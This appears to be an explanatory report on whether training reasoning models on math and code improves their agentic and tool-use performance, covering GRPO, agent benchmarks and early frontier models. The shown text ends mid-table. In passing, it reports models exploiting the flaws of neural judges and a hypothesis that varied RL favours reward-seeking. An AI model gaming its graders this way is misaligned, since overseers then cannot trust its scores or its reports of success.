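# Does training reasoning models on math and code improve their agentic and tool-use performance?

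## What is reasoning training, and what counts as agentic performance?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. Companies began releasing such models in 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, and trained the early ones mostly on math and programming problems because a computer can check the answers. These models now also power agents, which fix software, call tools, search for information or operate a computer over many steps. Scores on math and agent tests have both risen steeply since 2024, but laboratories also started training models directly on agent tasks, so the scores alone don't show how much the math and code training improved agent performance. That effect is an example of transfer, the change in performance on one kind of task that comes from training on another.

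### How the training works

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Pretraining sets those probabilities by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of existing text. Reasoning training then adjusts them by imitation or by trial and error.

Imitation is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good responses and changes the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. People can write the responses, but another model can write them far more cheaply. Training one model on the outputs or token probabilities of another is called distillation. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) openly document one case in *Nemotron-Cascade*. They had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write about eight solutions to each of 353,000 math prompts,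 then fine-tuned models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on the resulting 2.77 million examples, along with similar sets for code and science. A small model can learn to produce long chains of thought this way before any trial-and-error training.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. The model writes its own attempts, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. In RL with verifiable rewards, an automatic check produces the score. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published the best-known recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a math problem, the model must put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a rule compares it with the known answer. For a competitive-programming problem, a compiler runs the model's program against test cases. DeepSeek added an equally weighted reward for placing the reasoning between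 designated tags, but it did not score the reasoning itself. It also chose not to use a second neural network to judge reasoning tasks, because it had seen models learn to exploit the flaws of such judges. Math and code RL applies this kind of training to self-contained problems, which the model answers in one turn and normally without tools.

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is simple enough to work through by hand. ("Policy" is the RL term for whatever selects the actions, here the model.) For each question the algorithm samples a group of G answers, gives answer i a reward rᵢ, and turns the reward into an "advantage":

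Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answer and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three, weighting each answer by its advantage. A correct answer has a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer in the group. With one correct answer in sixteen, the group size DeepSeek used, the advantage is about +3.87.

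If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. RL of this kind therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to repair software. It set aside every problem that the model failed in all sixteen attempts, and brought them back later if the model had improved enough to solve them occasionally.

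The full quantity that GRPO maximises contains two brakes:

J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β·KL ) ]

The ratio ρᵢ compares the probability of answer i under the updated model with its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping the ratio removes the benefit of moving an answer's probability much further than ε allows in one round. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

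DeepSeek first ran this procedure on a pretrained model with no SFT, producing DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Over 10,400 updates, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its answers grew longer and included more rechecking and backtracking. DeepSeek trained the more polished DeepSeek-R1 with some SFT on conversational examples of reasoning, then RL, then a second round of SFT that included writing and other non-reasoning material, then a second round of RL that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. So even the standard example of a reasoning model owes its behaviour to several kinds of training, only one of which is RL on math and code.

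### From one answer to many actions

An agent works in a loop. For example, the model reads a bug report, reasons about where the fault might be, and requests a search of the code for a function name. This request is a tool call, a structured instruction to run a function, program or search. The model then reads the matches and decides what to do next. The scaffold is the program around the model that offers the tools, runs the actions and returns the results. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) noted in *Agentless* that agents at the time could take 30 or 40 turns of this loop on one software issue. Some scaffolds provide a menu of specialised tools. Others offer very little. The reference agent for the benchmark Terminal-Bench, as *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes it, sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open between turns.

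*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes both single-turn and agentic problems as Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of acting in a world whose next state depends on its present state and the action taken. A single-turn problem has only one step. The only state is the prompt, the only action is the whole response a, and the episode ends with a reward r(a). Training maximises the expected value of r(a). The paper applies this description mainly to RL on human preferences, but it also includes rule-checked answers, and math RL without tools fits the description too.

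The agent's version has many steps and hides part of the world. At step t the world is in some state sₜ, but the model receives only an observation oₜ of it. The model responds with aₜ, which may be plain text or an action that changes something, and the world moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with probabilities that depend on sₜ and aₜ. Training now maximises the expected value of a sum over the whole episode,

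E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Agentic RL is training in this setting: the model acts over many turns in an environment, and the reward depends on the outcome.

A competition math problem states everything the solver needs, but an agent may have to find information for itself. For example, a support agent cannot see that a customer's phone has no mobile data because airplane mode is on, so it has to think of that possibility, ask, and interpret the reply. An agent also has to notice and repair its own mistakes over long tasks, because if it needs 40 steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes a flawless run only about 45% of the time. Yang and colleagues point out that in software repair, the reward often comes only when the final patch passes its tests. If that is the only reward, GRPO gives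 the same advantage to every action in the run, from a pointless file search to the decisive edit.

The boundary is less sharp than the formalism makes it look. A chain of thought thousands of tokens long also involves many choices with a single reward at the end, which is one reason practice on math might carry over to agentic tasks. But a model working through a math problem receives no new information from outside in response to what it writes. Tool-integrated reasoning, in which the model calls a code interpreter while it works on a math problem, falls in between. The interpreter returns real results, but there is no customer to question and usually no large codebase to explore.

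### What the agent benchmarks demand

Five benchmarks recur in the evidence, and they demand rather different things of a model.

In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a real GitHub issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must edit the code to resolve the issue. The model succeeds if hidden tests that failed before its edit now pass and tests that passed before still pass. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the 500 issues come from a larger set drawn from 12 Python projects, and 93 software developers helped screen out unfair or badly specified ones.

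Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists compiling code, training models and configuring systems as typical examples. Each task comes with a written instruction, an isolated software environment, a reference solution and tests that check the result.

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) gives a model a request and descriptions of some functions. The model has to produce the right call with the right arguments, or recognise that no function fits. Version 3 added conversations that need calls over several turns.

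τ²-bench puts the model in the position of a customer-service agent for a shop, an airline or a telephone company. It has a database to query and change, a written company policy to follow, and a customer whom another language model plays. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, gave the telephone customer tools as well, so that the agent must talk the customer through steps such as switching off airplane mode.

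In OSWorld, the model operates a real desktop, typically by viewing screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard actions. The 369 tasks in *OSWorld* (2024) involve web and desktop applications, files, and workflows across several programs. After each task, scripts inspect the machine's final state, such as its files and application settings, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes.

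So "agentic performance" covers several loosely related skills. A model could be excellent at writing valid function calls and poor at getting a confused customer to restart a phone. Barres and colleagues partly separated these skills by also running the telephone tasks in a mode where the agent controlled all the tools itself. Success rates were around 20 percentage points lower when the agent had to work through a customer, and that drop has more to do with communication and coordination than with solving the underlying problem.

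Some of the benchmarks have also become less useful for comparing models. *Messier* (2026), a study that pools agent records from many benchmarks, reports a best combined score of 0.97 out of 1 on function-calling tests, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart. SWE-bench Verified has more serious problems. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could also reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Most published evidence on transfer still uses SWE-bench Verified, so differences between models' scores may come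 partly from how much of the benchmark was in each model's pretraining data.

Scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench are not comparable because the tasks have changed. The original had 80 tasks, according to Terminal-Bench's *Benchmarks* page. Version 2.0 had 89, and the latest revision repaired 28 of them, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page. Some of the 28 had time or memory limits too tight for valid solutions, and others had instructions that did not match their tests.

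### One benchmark, two different tests

A SWE-bench score may not involve an agent at all. Xia and colleagues built Agentless to show that software could be repaired without one. An agentless pipeline follows a fixed sequence of steps, so the model never chooses what happens next. The model first reads the issue and the project's file tree and picks out the files that look suspicious. It narrows those down to classes and functions, then to the places that need editing, and writes several candidate patches. Finally, it writes tests that reproduce the bug, and the pipeline runs them along with the project's existing tests and submits the highest-ranked patch.

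Each of those questions is a single-turn problem. Yang and colleagues describe the pipeline as a chain of such problems with checkable rewards, which makes it formally much closer to math and code RL than to an agent's loop. In a multi-turn scaffold, the model decides which file to open, when to run the tests and when to stop. An agentless score is therefore much weaker evidence than a multi-turn score of whether math training makes better agents, even though both are reported as "SWE-bench Verified".

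The gap between agentless and multi-turn scores can be large. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, resolved 57.6% of the issues with an agentless pipeline, according to NVIDIA's hosted copy of its model card. DeepSeek later ran the same model in its own multi-turn scaffold, where it resolved 44.6%. The difference in autonomy may not explain all 13 points. Yang and colleagues list the 57.6% among results that use 40 candidate patches and 40 tests per issue, and that kind of sampling raised their own Kimi-Dev model's score from 48.0% with one patch and one test to 60.4% with 40 of each.

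Multi-turn scores also vary with the scaffold. OpenAI's 2024 article reports that GPT-4's scores on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection of issues, ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval-based scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. The maintainers of SWE-bench therefore also run every model in the same simple loop with only a command shell. They warn against comparing results from the loop's first and second major releases, because the first picked the model's commands out of its ordinary text and the second requires formal tool calls. A model that reasons well but formats its calls badly could do better under the first release.

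### Four ways to compare

Researchers and laboratories use four kinds of comparison to judge whether reasoning training helps agents. These comparisons differ greatly in what they can establish.

The most common comparison is between a new model and its predecessor. In DeepSeek's model card for DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, the new model with thinking turned off beats R1-0528 by about 21 points on SWE-bench Verified, using the company's multi-turn scaffold. But DeepSeek had also continued pretraining on long documents and tuned the model specifically for tools and agent tasks. Such a comparison can show that agents improved, but it provides almost no evidence about which change was responsible, and any difference in exposure to the benchmark's answers also affects the result.

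A better option is to test one model before and after a single stage of training. Wang and colleagues did this throughout their pipeline, which started with SFT and then applied RL on human preferences, instruction following, math, code and software repair, in that order. Pretraining is the same before and after each stage, so memorised answers distort the difference less. The order still matters, since a gain during math RL may depend on earlier stages. In this pipeline, the SFT stage included 310,000 tool-use conversations, so the model had already seen tool calls before math RL began.

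Small test sets make these before-and-after differences hard to measure. For a model that succeeds on 40% of tasks, the standard error of one run is about 2 points on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, but about 5 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and about 7 on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. Repeating runs and using the same tasks before and after training help somewhat, but a 3-point gain on Terminal-Bench after a stage of math RL would still be weak evidence of a real improvement.

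The closest thing to a proper experiment is to train two models in the same way except for the data. Wang and colleagues did this with two 8-billion-parameter models. Both learned from the same reasoning examples, and one also learned from examples of direct answers without a chain of thought. After SFT, the two were level on AIME 2024, at 83.8% and 83.6%, but on SWE-bench Verified, run without an agent, the model with the extra data scored 26.1% and the other scored 30.2%. A clean design is hard to achieve even here, because the second model got more data as well as different data. To attribute an effect to math in particular, one would want a control model that received the same amount of training on something else. Such experiments are expensive, so academic groups mostly run them on small models, and the results may not hold for large ones.

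The last comparison takes one trained model and switches its thinking mode on and off. Nemotron-Cascade does this with a short flag in the user's message, and DeepSeek-V3.1 with a small change to the template that formats the conversation. Since the parameters are identical in both conditions, the comparison isolates the effect of thinking at the moment of use. It doesn't show whether reasoning training helped. With thinking off, the model still has the parameters that the training shaped, so if it performs just as well as an agent in that mode, the training may have helped a great deal or not at all. If it performs better with thinking on, the extra tokens might have helped a model with much less math in its training too. Sometimes the comparison isn't possible. DeepSeek-V3.1 supported ordinary tool calls only with thinking off, and DeepSeek published its software-agent scores only for that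 mode.

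## Why might practice on math and code make a better agent, and what does it leave out?

A model in math and code RL never deals with customers, search engines or half-configured servers. If the training still makes it a better agent, it must strengthen abilities that math, code and agentic tasks all need. These plausibly include planning, checking its own work, staying coherent over long outputs, and making fewer mistakes at each step.

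### Planning, checking and coherence

Hard math problems give a model practice in splitting a question into parts and solving them in a sensible order, which is also useful for repairing software. But a model can plan the whole solution to a math problem in advance, which an agent often can't do for its task. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of using a search tool to find the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to look up the film before it knows whose nationality to look up. Math practice might help it see that the task has two parts, but gives it no practice in changing a plan when a search returns something unexpected.

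Search agents provide some evidence about which abilities matter. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) took agents trained with RL on search tasks and made each one share control of a run with its own pre-RL version. For example, one version might reason and write the search queries while the other decided when to stop searching and extracted the final answer. The study tested all 16 ways of dividing these four roles and used Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint gain, to calculate each role's contribution. Query writing never accounted for more than 15% of the improvement. In small base models, the gain depended on reasoning and the decision to search improving together, while in larger models, extracting the answer accounted for more of the gain.

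Zhai and colleagues likewise found that RL mainly improved how their agent used the information it retrieved, with less effect on what it searched for. This is mildly encouraging for transfer, because drawing conclusions from a page of text is closer to math practice than operating a search engine. But both studies trained agents on search tasks, and neither tested whether math RL would improve the same roles.

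Checking one's own work is perhaps the most obvious skill that could carry over from math and code to agent tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero checked its work more as training went on, without being directly rewarded for it. An agent that rereads its patch before submitting it should do better than one that doesn't. But a model checks a math solution by looking for a flaw in its own reasoning, while an agent has to compare its beliefs with outside evidence, such as a failing test, and may then have to undo an earlier action.

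To test coherence separately from planning, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the complete plan for a long task and all the knowledge they needed to execute it. Accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps grew, partly because models made more mistakes once their earlier mistakes were in the context. Larger models were no less prone to this, but thinking before answering reduced the problem. This is good evidence that a chain of thought helps a model stay accurate over many steps, but it doesn't establish that training on math, in particular, produced the improvement.

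### How errors compound

Small improvements in accuracy matter much more to an agent than to a model answering one question. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and every step has to be right. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 98% per step, it succeeds about 67% of the time. A three-point gain that would look small on a test of single function calls nearly doubles the success rate on the long task. The length of task that the agent completes half the time rises from about 13 steps to about 34. If math and code training makes a model slightly more accurate at each step, it could greatly improve the model's score on a long agent benchmark.

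Real steps aren't independent, though. Long runs succeed less often than the formula predicts if one mistake makes the next more likely, and more often if the agent can repair its mistakes. Suppose the agent still errs on 5% of steps but notices and fixes three out of five errors before they do harm. Only 2% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the 20-step task succeeds 67% of the time, the same as for an agent with 98% accuracy and no repairs. Repairs take extra steps, so the agent needs spare turns. The mistakes also have to be reversible, and a payment sent to the wrong account may not be.

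Recovery from mistakes seems to be a large part of what agentic RL improves. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 actions each from a 4-billion-parameter model and its RL-trained version in identical situations. The tasks were FrozenLake, a simple grid-navigation game, and DeepCoder-MT, which involves writing programs over several turns. The trained model chose better actions in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of the programming ones. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just beforehand, those figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. Starting from the same errors, the trained model completed 51.3% of the FrozenLake tasks and 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 38.6% and 22.9% for the original model.

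The advantage shrank when Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, and on some tasks it reversed. An agent can therefore improve a lot without getting better at the typical step. These models were trained on agent tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether math RL builds the same ability to recover. But it suggests that accuracy per step, which math RL might improve, is only part of what an agent needs.

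### What a single-turn reward misses

In math RL without tools, the model produces only text, so no reward depends on how well it uses tools. Several other abilities also get no practice.

One skill that practice on math and code leaves out is deciding whether to call a tool. A model doing math RL has to work everything out for itself, so the training rewards long internal calculation even where an agent should run a program or look something up. Another is formatting the call correctly, without which an agent can't carry out even an excellent plan. DeepSeek's reward for placing the reasoning between tags shows that RL can train a format, but learning to put an answer in a box doesn't teach a model to name a function and fill in its arguments.

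Math problems also leave out unexpected tool results. The facts in a competition problem are normally correct and don't change while the model is working. But a tool may return an error message, an empty list or an outdated record, and the agent has to decide whether to believe it, try again or change its plan.

Single-turn training can make a model worse at asking the user questions. When a model responds to an ambiguous problem by asking what the user meant, the answer checker gives that response a reward of zero. If any other response in the GRPO group happens to match the stored answer, the question gets a negative advantage and the update makes asking less likely. The same happens when a model admits that a task is impossible. This is reasonable for problems with a known answer, but a customer-service agent that has learned never to ask will do badly.

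Knowing when to stop is a partial exception, because RL on math can improve how a reasoning model decides it has thought enough. But an agent must also judge whether the outside world has reached the right state, such as whether a bug is gone or a customer's phone has a connection. A single-turn episode ends as soon as the model answers, so the model never practises that judgement.

The last gap is credit assignment, which means working out which of an agent's many actions contributed to the result. Even training on agent tasks doesn't fully solve this. Zhu and colleagues found that rewarding individual steps made performance steadier across different turn limits on FrozenLake, where a computer can calculate the exact value of every move. No such calculation exists for BFCL, where two methods with finer-grained learning signals did about as well as ordinary GRPO.

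These omissions matter less if another stage of training covers them. In a pipeline like Nemotron-Cascade's, SFT on tool-use conversations comes first, so math RL only has to preserve the model's tool-use ability rather than teach it. In some cases, though, reasoning training has made tool use worse.

### Does RL add skills or bring them out?

How much RL on math could do for an agent also depends on whether RL creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set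 of math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

The two results are compatible. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and after RL it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. The average score on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%. With 128 attempts, however, the base model has about a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model still solves only one. In one training run by Yue and colleagues, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solvable in 256 attempts fell.

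A model that gets hundreds of tries at a math problem may reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level math questions. The base model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one chain of thought was sound. The researchers saw the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is very unlikely. Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, gave a different result. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that imitating a stronger teacher can bring in new ways of reasoning.

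*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by tracking a model's internal features during training. RL made small changes, mostly to formatting features in the later layers. Directly adjusting those features recovered about 80% of the gain from RL.

RL still matters for agents, because an ability that appears in one attempt out of fifty is close to useless in a 20-step task, and making it reliable may be most of what a user cares about. But the argument implies that RL needs far more sampling to unlock an agentic skill the base model rarely shows. Suppose the base model makes a sensible tool call in 5% of its attempts. A GRPO group of 16 attempts then contains at least one success 56% of the time, which gives the training something to reinforce. If the rate is one in 10,000, only about one group in 625 contains a success. A short run of RL should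 therefore help most where pretraining, or an earlier round of SFT, has already supplied the skill. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) examines this dependence on the starting rate by training base models to have different probabilities of a target behaviour before applying RL.

Replies to Yue and colleagues have mostly focused on whether the limit is inherent to RL or comes from the way people have used it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the missing signal to problems that the model never solves, and argues that a curriculum can move the model past its old limit. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs would change the result, and suggested that the lack of multi-turn interaction might be one cause of the limit.

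Zhai and colleagues tested that last possibility. They used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool on 200 questions, then gave the base and trained models 64 attempts each at every test question, with up to five rounds of search per attempt. On 100 questions that needed one search to build on another, the base model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. They read this as a real expansion of what the agent can do, but the evidence is weak because, if training had no effect, chance would produce a split at least this uneven more than a fifth of the time. Also, a model that can solve a question in 1% of attempts would fail all 64 about half the time, making the question look unsolvable.

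The comparison with SFT is more convincing. A copy of the model fine-tuned on example solutions to the same 200 questions solved only 73. The RL-trained model solved nine questions that the copy missed, and missed just one that the copy solved. However, the example solutions were built from the dataset's annotations, so better demonstrations might have narrowed the gap. On 100 math problems without tools, the RL-trained model solved 84, the same number as the base model. Practice with search apparently did not improve its math, which is a small reason not to assume that practice with math automatically improves search.

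Zhu and colleagues provide broader support for the idea that agentic RL is different. On their four interactive benchmarks, the RL-trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. Yet the trained model's individual actions were nearly as plausible under the base model as the base model's own. Compounding over many steps can explain both findings. If a base model picks a suitable action half the time at each of ten steps, it completes the whole sequence about once in 1,024 runs, so 64 attempts will usually all fail. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time, even though no single action is new. Whether that counts as a new skill is partly a matter of definition, but the distinction matters little to someone who needs the task done.

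### Variety in training

Math and code also cover a rather narrow range of tasks, which may affect the habits a model learns. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during RL.

The blog post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy model, that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely. Reward-seeking is the habit of working out what the grader will reward and providing it. In each environment, the model being trained can earn reward through either a local trick or a general way of reasoning, of which reward-seeking is the post's main example. Practising the general method in one environment also strengthens it in others. If it earns somewhat more reward on average than the tricks and carries over at least as well, adding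 environments makes it more likely to dominate, even if it is rare at the start. The post describes several of its own assumptions as unrealistic.

The same logic could apply to planning or checking. A model trained only on competition math can do well with tricks such as testing small numbers and guessing the pattern, which won't help it configure a server. Mixing in agent tasks should favour habits that help in both settings. If so, math and code would do more for agents as part of a varied programme than on their own.

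All of this assumes that lessons from one environment carry over to others. Zhang and Khattab (2026) doubt this in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*. They argue that even the best models are still poor at combining familiar skills to solve unfamiliar problems, so developers have to pay for new training data in each domain. They propose a better harness (their word for a scaffold) that breaks an unfamiliar task into calls that each resemble something the model has practised. An agentless pipeline does much the same for software repair.

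## Did the first frontier reasoning models turn out to be better agents?

The first frontier reasoning models were mostly better agents than their predecessors, but they improved much less as agents than at math and programming contests. These models were OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and its update, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all released between September 2024 and May 2025. Although newer models have long overtaken them, they are still useful evidence because labs were then only beginning to add agent training to math and code RL, and because the developers disclosed at least a little about what the training contained.

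### From GPT-4o to o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports ratings for the company's models on Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, had a rating of 808, in the 11th percentile of human competitors. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, reached 1258 (62nd percentile), and o1, with more RL, reached 1673 (89th). An early version of o3 reached 2724, ahead of 99.8% of competitors.

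The same models also improved at repairing software. On SWE-bench Verified, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 8.1 percentage points, o1 added another 8.6, and the early o3 added 22.8 more. OpenAI's official score for o1, as quoted by DeepSeek, was 48.9%. That implies GPT-4o resolved roughly a third of the issues, o1-preview about 40%, and the early o3 about 72%. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 69.1%, according to the technology site Beebom.

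Only part of this improvement is evidence about agents. OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files, so it tested the model with the fixed Agentless pipeline. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview therefore suggests that reasoning training made a model better at finding faults and writing patches, but not that o1-preview could carry out the whole task on its own.

The later steps involve tool training. OpenAI trained o1 to write and execute code in a secure environment, so that it could compile, test and revise a program within a single answer. OpenAI (2025) reports in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* that it used about ten times as much RL compute as before and trained both models through RL to use tools, including when to use them. OpenAI's system card for the two models gives examples such as searching the web or analysing data with Python in the middle of a chain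 of thought. The largest jump on SWE-bench Verified came with the model that had the most tool training, so one cannot attribute all 22.8 points to math and code.

OpenAI also tested its models on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 projects in web frameworks such as React and Django, most of which require work across several files. On its first attempt, o1 completed 63.9% of them. The gains OpenAI reports imply that o1-preview completed about 61% and GPT-4o about 51%. OpenAI concludes that reasoning skills extend beyond contests to practical programming, and the ten-point gain from GPT-4o to o1-preview supports that. But o1 beat o1-preview by 415 rating points on Codeforces and by only three percentage points on Astra, or about two projects.

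OpenAI's o1-ioi could have provided a much cleaner test. OpenAI made it by continuing RL on o1 with hard programming problems, to prepare for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The model reached a Codeforces rating of 1807 before OpenAI added any special method for selecting its answers. Running o1 and o1-ioi on the same agent tasks would have nearly isolated the effect of the extra code RL, but OpenAI's paper compares them only on contest problems.

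### Two models from one base

DeepSeek's models allow a better comparison, because DeepSeek built both V3, a conventional chat model, and R1 from the same pretrained model. Differences in pretraining therefore can't explain why R1 does better or worse. These are the scores from *DeepSeek-R1*:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (self-contained programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
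| Codeforces rating | 1134 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, agentless | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 49.6% | 53.3% |

R1 scored about 41 points higher than V3 in competition math and 30 higher on LiveCodeBench, but only seven higher on SWE-bench Verified and four higher on Aider-Polyglot. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 was worse than V3 at function calling, multi-turn conversation and JSON output.

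DeepSeek says the software engineering result was modest because it had done little RL on such tasks, as checking the model's patches takes too long. Each update in R1's training used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so it had to wait for 512 graded attempts. DeepSeek planned to avoid this delay in later versions by running the checks asynchronously or by collecting successful software repairs for SFT.

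This explanation implies that R1's math and contest training did not carry over strongly to software repair. Even the seven-point gain may overstate the transfer, because some of R1's improvement on SWE-bench Verified could have come from software engineering examples in DeepSeek's second round of SFT. That round used about 805,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them math and code. The code examples covered debugging and project work as well as contest problems, and the remaining quarter included program repair and front-end web development.

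The SFT data might also explain R1's poor function calling. The examples averaged 1.0 turns, and DeepSeek suggested that this could limit the model in longer conversations. Training on 800,000 examples of answering in a single turn may make a model worse at waiting for a tool's result, regardless of RL's effect.

Other models in DeepSeek's early 2025 comparison show that one model could be much better than another at math and programming contests but worse at repairing software. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, solved 16.0% of AIME 2024 and had a Codeforces rating of 717, yet it resolved 50.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than R1. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini solved 63.6% of AIME and had a rating of 1820, but it resolved 41.6% of the software issues, slightly fewer than V3.

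DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1, called R1-0528, reasoned for much longer. According to the news site The Decoder, it used an average of 23,000 tokens per question on AIME 2025, up from 12,000. Its accuracy on that test rose from 70.0% to 87.5%. This time the practical coding scores improved too. Aider-Polyglot rose from 53.3% to 71.6%, and SWE-bench Verified, still run with an agentless pipeline, rose from 49.2% to 57.6%. DeepSeek had said it would add more software-engineering data to later versions, so these gains could come from new data, longer reasoning or both.

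DeepSeek's release note for R1-0528 also lists support for function calling and JSON output. The company published tool-use scores for the R1 line for the first time. According to NVIDIA's copy of the model card, R1-0528 scored 37.0% on the multi-turn part of BFCL. On τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, it completed 53.5% of the airline tasks and 63.9% of the retail tasks. The model card has no such scores for the original R1, so it isn't clear from these results how much the update helped.

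### Less emphasis on contests

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 as a single model that could either answer directly or reason first, in a mode called extended thinking. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2025) states that the company had "optimized somewhat less" for math and computer science competition problems and shifted its focus to tasks that businesses use models for.

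The model did very well at software repair. Anthropic gave it a command shell, a file editor and a planning tool, and let it decide what to run and edit in a single session. With extended thinking off, it resolved 63.7% of the 489 issues that worked on Anthropic's computers, or about 62.3% of the full 500. In a second test, Anthropic sampled several attempts at each issue, threw out patches that broke existing tests, and used a scoring model to pick the best of the rest. This raised the score on the same 489 issues to 70.3%, a gain of 6.6 points, which is nearly as large as R1's lead over V3.

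Reasoning may still have contributed to the 63.7%. Extended thinking was off, but the model wrote down its thoughts in the planning tool as it worked. Anthropic used the same tool on τ-bench, where it reported state-of-the-art results, and told the model in the airline instructions to make better use of it. The company also raised the limit on steps from 30 to 100 to leave room for the extra thinking, although most runs finished in under 30 and only one went past 50. Anthropic did not publish matching scores with extended thinking on for either benchmark, so its results don't show how much the mode itself added.

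Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows that a laboratory could build a leading software agent while putting less weight on contests than its competitors did, but not that contest training was useless. "Somewhat less" could still mean a great deal of contest training, and Anthropic did not disclose the amounts. The scaffolds also differed, with Claude working as an agent while o1 and R1 got their scores of about 49% from a fixed pipeline.

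### Independent tests

METR, a research organisation that evaluates how well AI models work autonomously, tested all of these models as agents. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To complete them, a model has to run commands in a computer's terminal, read the results and adjust.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure that METR uses to summarise the results. Human experts do the tasks first, and the time they take sets each task's length. The model attempts every task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. A model with a 30-minute horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert half an hour, though the model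 itself may take more or less time.

In June 2025, METR published the following estimates, in minutes:

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | 80% horizon |
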